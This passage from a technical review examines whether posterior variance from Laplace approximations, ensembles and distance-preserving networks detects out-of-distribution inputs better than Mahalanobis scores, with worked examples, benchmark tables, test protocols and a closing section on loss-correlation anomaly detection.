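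The score in this experiment can't have been the logit variance, so its AUROC of 0.90 doesn't show that the squared norm is a good score. Raising $\lambda$ divides every logit variance by a constant, which can't change how inputs rank, yet raising it from 1 to 7 lowered the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.903 to 0.888. Zhdanov and colleagues attribute the benefit to higher entropy on OOD inputs, which is a property of the averaged prediction.

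In a two-class problem, averaging over this posterior largely cancels the norm. When the logit variance is large, MacKay's approximation to the average probability tends to

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{8\lambda}{\pi}}\;\frac{\hat{w}^\top\varphi}{\lVert\varphi\rVert}\right)$$

which depends on the direction of the features but not their length. Take two inputs with features in the same direction, norms of 20 and 10, and mean logits of 10 and 5. With a precision of 10, their averaged probabilities are 0.92 and 0.90. The posterior may therefore help for the same reason that normalising the features helps the Mahalanobis score. The benchmarks have more than two classes, so this is only a plausible explanation.

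Another of their experiments supports the vanishing-curvature explanation. They started with five easily separated CIFAR-100 classes, including flowers and insects, and replaced them one at a time with kinds of tree. Identity curvature detected OOD inputs better than the ordinary Laplace approximation at first, but worse once all the classes were trees. Similar classes keep $p(1-p)$ away from zero, so the curvature retains information about the training data.

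Changing the training method made more difference than removing the curvature. The ordinary Laplace approximation had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.919 on CIFAR-10 after training with a method that seeks flatter minima of the loss, compared with 0.900 for identity curvature after normal training.

Weights estimated from ID data can also make the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the score's covariance matrix with the identity matrix, using ImageNet features from a ResNet-50. As they did, the Gaussian model fitted the ID features less well, but OOD detection steadily improved.

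### Networks that preserve distance

If training discards information, one remedy is to constrain the network so that it can't. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, study the overlap of ID and OOD features under the name feature collapse. To prevent it, they use a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires that for any two inputs

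$$L_1\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

with $L_1 > 0$. The lower bound stops the network from giving different inputs the same features, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps.

The usual way to impose this combines residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual layer computes $x + h(x)$, and spectral normalisation rescales the weights in $h$ to limit how much $h$ can stretch distances. If $h$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c < 1$, the layer multiplies any distance by between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Three layers with $c = 0.1$ give bounds of 0.73 and 1.33. With twelve layers and $c = 0.9$, the lower bound is only $10^{-12}$, so the network could still shrink distances almost to zero.

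Three methods build on this idea. SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process of Liu and colleagues, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. DUE, by van Amersfoort and colleagues, approximates the Gaussian process differently, summarising the training data by a few representative points. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) applies the same constraint and measures the density of the features.

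The RBF kernel also removes the norm problem because it gives every input the same prior variance. If the curvature vanishes, SNGP's variance becomes nearly constant instead of varying with the norm, and its AUROC is close to 0.5.

Reports conflict on how much these methods help. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, states that SNGP matches a deep ensemble at OOD detection while using little more computation than one network. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* concluded that no earlier single-network method, including SNGP, was competitive with ensembles. These results may also be weak evidence about posterior variance. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) follows Liu and colleagues in scoring inputs by the highest averaged probability instead.

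Van Amersfoort and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data. With the constraint, the AUROC of one Gaussian-process method rose from 0.498 to 0.959 and that of another from 0.876 to 0.958. But they also switched from a VGG-19, which has no residual connections, to a wide ResNet, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from preserving distance.

Later papers report smaller gains. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) adds a bi-Lipschitz constraint to a neural process, a network that predicts a distribution over functions. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the area under its precision–recall curve was 0.906, compared with about 0.87 for four similar models without the constraint and 0.810 for an ordinary network. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces a soft penalty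 with exact control of the bi-Lipschitz bounds. This helped a network trained on images of clothing detect letters and handwritten digits as OOD.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints can reduce feature collapse but did not consistently improve detection across OOD datasets. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) tested SNGP on two interlocking crescents of points. With $c = 0.1$, SNGP did not fully separate the training region from its surroundings, which the paper attributes to a loose bound on how much the network can stretch distances.

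In practice, the constraint often guarantees nothing. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, sets SNGP's bound on the stretch of each weight matrix to 6, but the argument for a lower bound only holds when the stretch is below 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained ResNets. They constrain batch normalisation in DUE, but SNGP does not. Their network also reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 640 features, and no continuous function can do this without giving some different possible inputs the same features.

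Dogs could go undetected even if the network met the constraint exactly. The constraint preserves distances between pixel values, which are a poor measure of similarity between photographs. A dog's features would differ from every cat's, but cats' features would also differ from one another. The dog can be detected only if its features are unusual compared with the spread among cats.

### Using the gradients of all layers

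The full Laplace approximation can distinguish two inputs with the same features, because the gradients for earlier layers also depend on the activations in those layers. For example, take a network that computes

$$f = w(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2), \qquad w = a_1 = 1,\quad a_2 = 0$$

and suppose that $x_2 = 0$ in every training input. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) both have the feature value 1, so their last-layer variances are equal. The gradient with respect to $a_2$ is $wx_2$, which is 0 for the first input and 5 for the second. Since the data don't constrain $a_2$, a prior precision of 10 adds 25/10 = 2.5 to the variance of the second input.

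This doesn't remove the norm problem. As the curvature approaches zero, the variance approaches the squared length of the whole gradient divided by $\lambda$. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) derives the average variance on a new dataset for very wide networks, assuming that the training gradients have equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other. One term in the result grows with the distance between the new data and the training data, as the argument for posterior variance requires. Another is the average squared gradient length, so OOD inputs with short gradients can still have a low variance.

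Experiments don't settle whether the extra layers are worth the extra computation. Daxberger and colleagues usually did better with the last layer alone, but Nodet and George, who looked for misclassified images, did better with all layers. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the last-layer shortcut as extensively justified in earlier work. Using all layers is most worth trying when the oracle shows that the last layer's features lack the necessary information.

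### Testing a trained network

To run the oracle test, an engineer can train the network without one class and use that class as OOD data. The engineer then trains the linear oracle on the features of some ID and OOD inputs and measures its AUROC on the rest. If the oracle and the Mahalanobis score both have an AUROC near 0.5, the features probably don't separate the ID and OOD inputs well, and a network with broader pre-training may help. If the oracle does well and the detectors do not, the features contain the needed information but the detectors weight the wrong directions.

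A class used as OOD data must be removed from the training set. Balachandran describes a test on scanned documents in which memos served as OOD data although the network had trained on them. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.555, which rose to 0.937 after retraining without memos. An oracle AUROC of almost exactly 1 with detector AUROCs below 0.65 suggests this mistake. In controlled tests, this pattern appeared in 18 of 20 cases with such a leak and in one of 32 clean cases.

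The engineer can check for the norm problem with ID data alone by computing the rank correlation between the posterior variance and the squared feature norm on held-out inputs. A correlation close to 1 suggests that the variance measures little besides the norm. The engineer can then compare the curvature along typical ID features with $\lambda$ to see whether the prior outweighs the data. If it does, the engineer should first check that the Laplace approximation uses the summed loss and the same weight penalty as training.

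## Checking the effect of more training data

More training data narrows the parameter posterior. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited ID data, the posterior would shrink to a point and epistemic uncertainty would disappear. OOD inputs would still exist, so they conclude that epistemic uncertainty can't measure whether an input is OOD. They also claim that, in practice, Bayesian methods and ensembles get worse at separating ID from OOD inputs as ID data accumulate.

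Li and colleagues took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1k and fitted a linear last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, with a Laplace approximation over its weights. They projected the logits onto two dimensions and plotted the confidence of the averaged prediction across that plane for training sets of increasing size. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and the plot looked more like the MAP estimate's. They call this worse performance, but they plotted confidence and did not report AUROC.

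### Smaller variances, same ranking

We can test the objection exactly in linear regression, where posterior variance and the Mahalanobis distance rank inputs identically. The table shows the earlier example with 10,001 training inputs instead of 101, and with the same mean and covariance.

| Input | $D$ | Variance, $n = 101$ | Variance, $n = 10{,}001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0.050 $s^2$ | 0.0005 $s^2$ |
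| At the 95% threshold | 6 | 0.070 $s^2$ | 0.0007 $s^2$ |
| (0, 4) | 64 | 0.650 $s^2$ | 0.0065 $s^2$ |

Every variance falls by a factor of about 100, and the ratio between the two inputs stays at 13. If the engineer resets the threshold on held-out ID data, the detector makes the same decisions as before. Keeping the old threshold of 0.070 $s^2$ would make the detector accept every input up to 26 standard deviations from the mean. Estimating the variances from samples doesn't change this conclusion, because the relative error of an estimated variance doesn't depend on the variance's size.

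More data can even improve the ranking. With the Gaussian prior from the earlier example and 101 training inputs, (15, 0) had a higher variance than (0, 4), although (0, 4) has the larger Mahalanobis distance. With 10,001 inputs, the prior has little effect, and the variance is 0.0057 $s^2$ at (15, 0) and 0.0064 $s^2$ at (0, 4), which matches the order of their Mahalanobis distances.

The averaged confidence of a classifier behaves differently. Suppose a two-class network gives an ID input a mean logit of 2.5 with variance 1, and an OOD input a mean logit of 3 with variance 20. A hundred times as much data divides both variances by 100 and, for simplicity, leaves the means alone. MacKay's approximation then gives these confidences:

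| Input | Training data | Logit variance | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | original | 1 | 0.893 |
| OOD | original | 20 | 0.733 |
| ID | 100 times as much | 0.01 | 0.924 |
| OOD | 100 times as much | 0.2 | 0.947 |

The MAP estimate alone gives a confidence of 0.924 for the ID input and 0.953 for the OOD input. With the original data, averaging over the posterior correctly makes the OOD input look more unusual than the ID input. With more data, the averaged confidences return almost to those of the MAP estimate, so the OOD input again gets the higher confidence. The logit variance of the OOD input is 20 times that of the ID input with either training set. With the larger set, mutual information is still more than ten times as high for the OOD input.

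The objection therefore holds for scores computed from the averaged prediction, such as its confidence or entropy. With enough data, these scores lose whatever the posterior added to a single network. Several of the Bayesian results in earlier sections, including those of Izmailov and colleagues, use such a score. The objection also shows that a small variance doesn't prove an input is familiar. But if the posterior's variances all shrink at the same rate, they still rank inputs as well as before, so the practical claim doesn't follow from the shrinking.

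### Directions that the data never constrain

The posterior shrinks to a point only if the data determine every parameter. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the data could come close to doing so, because a linear layer from 512 features to three classes has only 1,536 weights, not counting the intercepts.

A whole network is different. In the Laplace procedure, each training image adds at most one gradient per logit to the curvature. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with ten logits each, can therefore constrain at most 500,000 directions in parameter space, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. In the remaining directions the curvature is zero and the posterior keeps the prior variance $\tau^2$. If $g_\perp$ is the part of a new input's gradient that lies in those directions, it adds

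$$\tau^2\lVert g_\perp\rVert^2$$

to the logit variance, however precisely the data determine everything else. More images reduce this term only if their gradients point in new directions.

Multiplying the three-feature classifier's training set by 100 lowers the logit variance from 0.87 to 0.57 for the clear images and from 0.38 to 0.004 for the ambiguous ones. The variance for the clear images falls slowly because the network also becomes more confident, so each image does less to reduce it. The training images never use the third feature, and the variance of an image with that feature stays at 6.9, so it stands out more.

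Unconstrained parameters don't always make the output uncertain, however. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and more units than the true function needs. For example, one unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 2 computes $4x$ for positive $x$. Two units whose four weights are all $\sqrt{2}$ compute the same function. The squared weights sum to 8 in both cases, so the two versions fit the data equally well and have the same weight penalty. The posterior over the weights therefore stays wide even with unlimited data, but the output variance vanishes once the data determine the function.

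Rügamer checked the simpler case of a network with exactly the right number of units, where the only remaining freedom is to swap units. As the training set grew from 64 to 16,384 points, the output variance fell towards zero while the total variance of the weights stayed constant. The training inputs came from a Gaussian, which covers the whole input space, so training points could fall in any region. A wide posterior over the weights is therefore no evidence that a detector will work, because detection requires output variance that is larger at OOD inputs than at ID inputs.

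### Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty

*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty vanishes if the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values. It also notes that the uncertainty can stay large at OOD inputs, where the training data do not constrain the model.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example in which more data from the training distribution never reduces the mutual information at a new input. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and all the training data are at 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at 1 equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect on the labels at 0. The mutual information at 1 remains $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many labels one collects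 at 0. A single label at 1 reduces it to zero.

This is a counterexample to the claim that epistemic uncertainty disappears with unlimited ID data. Detection is also perfect here, since the mutual information at 0 is zero for any amount of data. The usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce omits where the data come from. Young distinguishes between epistemic uncertainty that more data from the training distribution would remove and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. OOD detection with large training sets depends on the second kind.

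If a small share of the training inputs are at 1, the uncertainty eventually vanishes, but only once the training set is large enough to contain some of them. If that share is one in 10,000, training on a thousand examples leaves the uncertainty almost unchanged.

More in-distribution data can also increase the uncertainty. In another of Young's examples, two Gaussian processes agree within the training region but differ in how strongly the function varies outside it. At an input just outside that region, the mutual information rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32. The extra data made each process's prediction there more precise, which made the two processes easier to tell apart.

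In linear regression, by contrast, the prior allows only straight lines, so ID data determine the output everywhere. Uncertainty at OOD inputs may therefore remain or vanish as the training set grows, depending on whether the prior lets the function outside the training region vary independently of the function inside it.

### Ensembles of larger networks

Experiments have found that ensembles of larger networks disagree less, even though larger networks have more unconstrained directions. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks with increasingly wide hidden layers on handwritten digits. As the width increased, mutual information fell on both the digits and the OOD data, which were pictures of clothing, and the gap between the two averages narrowed. The AUROC nevertheless rose slightly. As in linear regression, the size of the uncertainty does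 not determine the quality of the ranking.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network already averages over many smaller ones inside it, so an ensemble of wide networks resembles an ensemble of ensembles. In an explicit ensemble of ensembles, the disagreement between sub-ensembles vanishes as each one grows, because their averages all approach the same prediction. To test the effect on detection, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and used the disagreement between groups to detect images of house numbers. The AUROC declined slowly as the groups grew. Kirsch attributes this to the vanishing disagreement, but the number of groups also fell from 24 to 2. For roughly Gaussian outputs, having fewer groups raises the standard error of a variance estimate from about 29% to 141% of the true variance, which could explain the decline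 by itself.

Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by switching off different sets of weights. Together they recovered most of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble. But their predictive entropy was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's, so restoring the disagreement did not by itself improve detection.

The ranking did fail in other experiments. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) varied network width and training-set size, using ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with mutual information as the score. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks with little data and for small networks with a lot of data. Large networks with a lot of data detected the house numbers well. The result for small networks, for which Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation,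 fits the practical claim by Li and colleagues, since adding data made the detector worse than guessing. With digits as ID data and clothing as OOD data, average uncertainty was higher on the OOD data at every combination of network width and training-set size.

More training data also didn't fix the failure that Grefsrud and colleagues found on synthetic data. The standard deviations from the ensemble and from dropout stayed near zero on OOD points for every training-set size from 250 to 10,000 points.

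These results concern ensembles, whose disagreement may not match the posterior variance. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) analyses networks with random hidden units, where only the last layer is trained. The variance across an ensemble of these networks measures how much the predictions would change if the networks had more units. It equals a Bayesian posterior variance when the features are Gaussian, but can differ from it considerably otherwise.

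Young derives the difference between the ensemble variance and the posterior variance exactly for linear models with more parameters than data points and no label noise. Gradient descent never changes the weights in directions that the training data doesn't constrain, so each ensemble member keeps its random starting values there. If these have variance $\alpha^2$, the ensemble variance at an input is $\alpha^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2$, where $x_\perp$ is the part of the input in those directions. The posterior variance is $\tau^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2$. The difference is harmless for OOD detection, since the factor $\alpha^2/\tau^2$ is the same for every input and the two scores therefore rank inputs identically. Young treats it as a failure because the size of the ensemble's uncertainty depends on a training setting.

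A second result by Young is more damaging, but it applies to networks trained on many datasets to output the Bayesian prediction directly. In a noisy version of the hidden-bit example, each member of an ensemble of these networks learns to answer "50%" at input 1. The ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training, while the correct value was 0.368 nats throughout.

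### Evidence from small training sets

If a posterior helps less as data accumulate, it should help most when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with training sets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 handwritten digits and of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For the digits, they compared an ordinary small convolutional network with a Bayesian version. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and used the pre-trained weights to set the prior of the Bayesian version. They used a mean-field approximation of the posterior and drew 500 networks from it. The table averages their AUROCs over four OOD datasets for each ID dataset.

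| Score | Network | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | ordinary | 0.468 | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.905 |
| Predictive entropy | Bayesian | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information | Bayesian | 0.867 | 0.904 | 0.953 | 0.687 |
| Highest logit | ordinary | 0.414 | 0.504 | 0.761 | 0.907 |
| Highest averaged logit | Bayesian | 0.892 | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.926 |
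| Distance to nearby training logits | ordinary | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.922 | 0.818 |
| Same, with averaged logits | Bayesian | 0.846 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.813 |

On digits, predictive entropy's lead over ordinary entropy shrank from 0.39 to 0.16 as the training set grew, as expected under the surviving version of the objection. But mutual information, the epistemic score, improved from 0.867 to 0.953 with more in-distribution data, at least up to 5,000 images.

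Part of the Bayesian network's lead comes from comparing it with a weak baseline. With 500 training digits, the ordinary network classified 84.2% of test digits correctly and the Bayesian one 92.6%. The ordinary network's entropy also had an AUROC of only 0.145 on characters from other alphabets, which lowers its average. A distance score from the same ordinary network reached 0.860, about as high as mutual information. Raina and Schmah did not test the Mahalanobis score, so their results don't show that the posterior beats it.

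With CIFAR-10, the Bayesian versions of the entropy and highest-logit scores beat the ordinary versions by 0.02 or less, and mutual information did far worse than ordinary entropy. Raina and Schmah blame the prior, which was a simple Gaussian for CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two Gaussians for digits. The two experiments also differ in architecture, pre-training and images, so the prior is only one possible cause.

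### Plotting AUROC against training-set size

An engineer can check for these effects by training on a tenth, a third and all of the data, with one class left out as OOD data. At each size, the engineer resets the threshold and computes the AUROC of the posterior variance, the averaged confidence, the single network's confidence and the Mahalanobis score. Falling variances are harmless if the AUROC holds steady. If the averaged confidence approaches the single network's while the variance keeps a higher AUROC, the detector should use the variance. If the AUROC of an ensemble's variance falls as data are added, repeating the test with a wider network and with a Laplace approximation helps show whether the network's size or the ensemble caused the drop.

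## Running the comparison and reading the result

A fair comparison computes posterior variance and the Mahalanobis score from the same trained network on the same test inputs. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* shows that the posterior variance $g^\top C g$, with the inverse of the Fisher information matrix as $C$, is itself a Mahalanobis distance, but between gradients instead of features. It concludes that the variance is large if and only if the input is OOD, but this holds only if "OOD" means far away in gradient space. Experiments are needed to find out whether new classes or damaged images are far away in that space.

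### A test protocol

1. Write down the scores and metrics in advance: one measure of posterior variance, one Mahalanobis variant, AUROC and FPR95. Add the single network's highest probability as a control, since it needs neither a posterior nor a covariance matrix.
2. Fix the split of the ID data into training, validation and test sets. Train one network and compute every score from it. If the posterior is an ensemble, compute the Mahalanobis score in each member and average the results, so that both scores use the same networks.
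3. Set every adjustable number with ID data alone. This includes the prior variance, the number of samples and any constant added to the covariance matrix.
4. Collect near OOD, far OOD and noise test sets, and remove stray ID images from them.
5. Report AUROC and FPR95 for each test set separately.
6. Repeat everything with at least five random seeds, and report the difference between the scores for each seed.

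Using the same network for both detectors matters because the Mahalanobis score can work well with one network and poorly with another of similar accuracy, as Müller and Hein found. If each detector used a different network, a difference in their results could come from the networks rather than the detectors.

ID images in an OOD set make good detectors look worse and shrink the differences between them. Suppose 10% of the OOD set shows ID classes, and the detector treats these images like any other ID image. A true AUROC of 0.95 then appears as 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, and a true FPR95 of 20% appears as 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95% = 27.5%. An engineer can look for such images in a random sample of the OOD set and among the images that either score ranks as most familiar. The person who decides which images to remove should not know how each score ranked them.

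A detector that wins on most test sets can still have the lower average AUROC. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID data. A deep ensemble beat a nearest-neighbour score on house numbers (AUROC 0.877 against 0.850) and on new classes from CIFAR-100 (0.878 against 0.849). It lost on random noise (0.893 against 0.991), and this one easy test set gave the nearest-neighbour score the higher average, 0.897 against 0.883.

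The same experiments show why one seed is not enough. Ray reports that removing CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class together, raised the average AUROC from 0.937 to 0.948. Both figures come from a single seed. Over five seeds, the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085. If the version without it varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.012, about as large as the reported improvement.

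In papers that treat OOD as the positive class, such as the one by Raina and Schmah, FPR95 is instead the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the ten-input example at the start, the detector has to reject every input with a score of 4 or more to catch all five OOD inputs. It then also rejects two of the five ID inputs, so FPR95 is 40% rather than 60%.

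### How tuning flatters a detector

A detector tuned on OOD inputs will do well on inputs of the same kind, but may not do well on others. For example, the prior variance sets the logit variance in directions that the training data do not constrain, and has little effect elsewhere. Suppose random noise activates features that no training image uses, while images of a new class activate features that training images also use. The table shows the averaged confidence for two prior variances, computed with MacKay's approximation.

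| Input | Mean logit | Logit variance, small prior | Confidence | Logit variance, large prior | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 3 | 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.5 | 0.940 |
| New class | 4 | 1 | 0.967 | 1 | 0.967 |
| Noise | 6 | 1 | 0.994 | 100 | 0.720 |

With the small prior variance, the classifier assigns higher confidence to the noise than to the ID input. The large prior variance fixes this, so an engineer who tunes on noise will choose it. But the classifier still assigns higher confidence to the new class than to the ID input, so the detector has improved only on the kind of input used for tuning.

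In 2020, Kristiadi and colleagues tuned their prior variance on noise images in this way, then compared the confidence of a last-layer Laplace approximation with that of the single trained network over ten trials. Their test inputs included LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes, and noise images with pixel values 2,000 times as large as normal. They did not test the Mahalanobis score.

| ID data | OOD data | Single network | Logits divided by a constant | Last-layer Laplace |
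|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.109 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.999 |

The AUROC rose by less than 0.02 on photographs and by about 0.9 or more on noise. Tuning is not the only possible reason for the larger gain on noise, because the theory behind the method also predicts an improvement far from the data. Tuning also did not guarantee success, since the last-layer version reached an AUROC of only 0.096 on scaled noise when the ID data were handwritten digits. The photographs are better evidence about new kinds of OOD input, and the posterior added little on them. On CIFAR-10, dividing the logits by a constant achieved up to half of that improvement.

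The same mistake can inflate the results of Mahalanobis detectors. If one layer responds to the texture of house numbers and another to unfamiliar objects, a regression fitted to house numbers will put most of its weight on the first layer. Lee and colleagues fitted their layer weights to house numbers, and their detector did worse on house numbers when they tuned it on altered ID images instead. Comparing their fully tuned score with an untuned posterior would mostly measure the benefit of tuning on house numbers.

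Tuning can also inflate a method's score by chance. If ten settings are equally good and their measured AUROCs have independent errors, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. To avoid both problems, an engineer can choose the prior variance by the marginal likelihood, which needs only the training data. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* takes this approach. Kristiadi and colleagues object that criteria based on ID data assess the model only near that data. This is a fair reason not to rely on the resulting confidence far from the data, but a detector that needs OOD examples to set its prior is solving an easier task.

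### Posterior scores beside the Mahalanobis score

Ray's experiments include a direct comparison on images, using versions of ResNet-18 for all the networks. The ensemble's score was the variance of the predicted probabilities across five networks, summed over the classes. Dropout and EpiNet used mutual information over 20 passes. EpiNet adds a small network that takes the features and a random vector as input, and measures how much the prediction changes with the random vector. The OOD sets were images of house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes without a counterpart in CIFAR-10, and Gaussian noise.

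| Score | Accuracy on ID data | House numbers | New classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 87.1% | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.1% | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 93.0% | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 |
| EpiNet, mutual information | 89.0% | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.900 |
| Ensemble, probability variance | 95.3% | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 |

The posterior-based scores beat the Mahalanobis score on every set, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the Mahalanobis score came from the least accurate network in the table. The Mahalanobis score was also unusually poor. Lee and colleagues' unrefined version had reached 0.939 on house numbers, although with a larger network. The highest probability, from the same network as the Mahalanobis score, came within 0.02 of the ensemble on house numbers and beat the ensemble on noise.

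Ray's own detector computes a Mahalanobis score from normalised features of two layers, then uses a small network to combine it with two other scores. It reached 0.937 on house numbers, 0.908 on new classes and 1.000 on noise. The small network had trained on other house numbers and on noise from the same generator. A related version scored almost the same without the house numbers in training (0.922) as with them (0.916). Both versions trained on noise, so the perfect score on noise doesn't show how the detector handles unfamiliar inputs. The result for new classes is more informative and suggests that a distance score can perform better than the plain Mahalanobis row indicates.

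The OpenOOD benchmark allows an indirect comparison. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data, the best of the ordinary last-layer Laplace approximations in *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation* beat the benchmark's unnormalised Mahalanobis score on both near and far OOD data, by 0.02 to 0.23 AUROC. But the two results may come from different networks, and the Laplace score was computed from the averaged prediction instead of the posterior variance. No published test appears to compare logit variance with Mahalanobis++ on the same image classifier.

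### Medical, tabular and regression data

In medical and tabular data, researchers have mostly compared posteriors with each other. In *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zepf, Wanna and colleagues (2024) built a Laplace approximation for networks that outline structures in medical images. They reported that it detected OOD images better than dropout or ensembles did on three datasets, and found that the variance of the pixels worked better for this than mutual information. They did not compare their method with the Mahalanobis score. A reviewer suggested that the distribution of the features should also play a role in detection.

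Toure and Stephens trained a network on hospital records to predict deaths in intensive care from 44 variables, and used newborns as OOD data. Over five seeds, they compared posterior variance, mutual information and their own per-class score against the highest predicted probability. In their work on products of random matrices, they compared different posteriors and an ensemble on similar records. Neither comparison includes the Mahalanobis score, which would be easy to add because with 44 variables one can compute the distance from the raw inputs, without a network. Newborns probably differ from adults on several of these variables, so even this simple check might do well.

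Regression studies often measure something other than detection. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained networks to predict three coefficients of a turbulence model from two inputs. They compared an ensemble of 40 networks, dropout, variational inference and a Gaussian process outside the training range. The Gaussian process and the ensemble had similar errors there, and the ensemble gave the true values the highest probability in both tests. These results show how well the error bars match the errors, not how well they rank inputs. With two inputs, an engineer could detect extrapolation by checking each against its training range, and a posterior-based detector would have to improve on that.

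No one appears to have directly compared posterior variance and the Mahalanobis score on OOD text for language models either. The closest result uses posterior samples in a different way.

### Measuring how losses move together

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) aims to detect outputs that a network produced in an unusual way, even when they look normal. It assumes the engineer has a trusted set of inputs on which the network works normally. If a new input relies on the same parts of the network as the trusted inputs, a small change to the parameters should affect the losses on both in similar ways.

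The method has four steps:

1. Take the network's own prediction for each input as its label, since new inputs have no true label.
2. Draw parameter settings near the trained weights by local Langevin sampling, using a separate set of normal inputs to compute the gradients.
3. Record the loss of every trusted input and every new input at each setting. This gives each input a series of losses.
4. Correlate the new input's series with that of each trusted input, and average the correlations. A low average marks the input as anomalous.

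For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues average within each class and keep the highest class average, because a normal input should behave like the inputs of at least one class.

Their starting point was the covariance between losses, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. They found that anomalous inputs tend to have an inflated loss variance, which can dominate the covariance. For example, let the trusted input's loss have a standard deviation of 0.1, and let all the losses have the same mean:

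| New input | Standard deviation of its loss | Correlation | Covariance | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Anomalous | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.08 |

By covariance, the anomalous input looks more closely related to the trusted one than the normal input does. Correlation removes the effect of the variance and ranks them correctly. The last column shows an alternative that Keenan and colleagues also tested, the concordance correlation coefficient:

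$$\frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_1,\ell_2)}{s_1^2+s_2^2+(m_1-m_2)^2}$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two losses, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$. Concordance falls when the variances or the means differ, so an inflated variance counts as a sign of an anomaly.

The connection to posterior variance is clearest under a Laplace approximation. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two losses, their covariance is about $g_1^\top C g_2$, and the correlation is

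$$\frac{g_1^\top C g_2}{\sqrt{g_1^\top C g_1}\,\sqrt{g_2^\top C g_2}}$$

The correlation's denominator contains the posterior variance of each loss, so the correlation score divides out the quantity that a variance detector would use. The inflated loss variance fits the argument for posterior variance, but the correlation score's success does not show how well variance would work alone.

### Results on backdoors and OOD images

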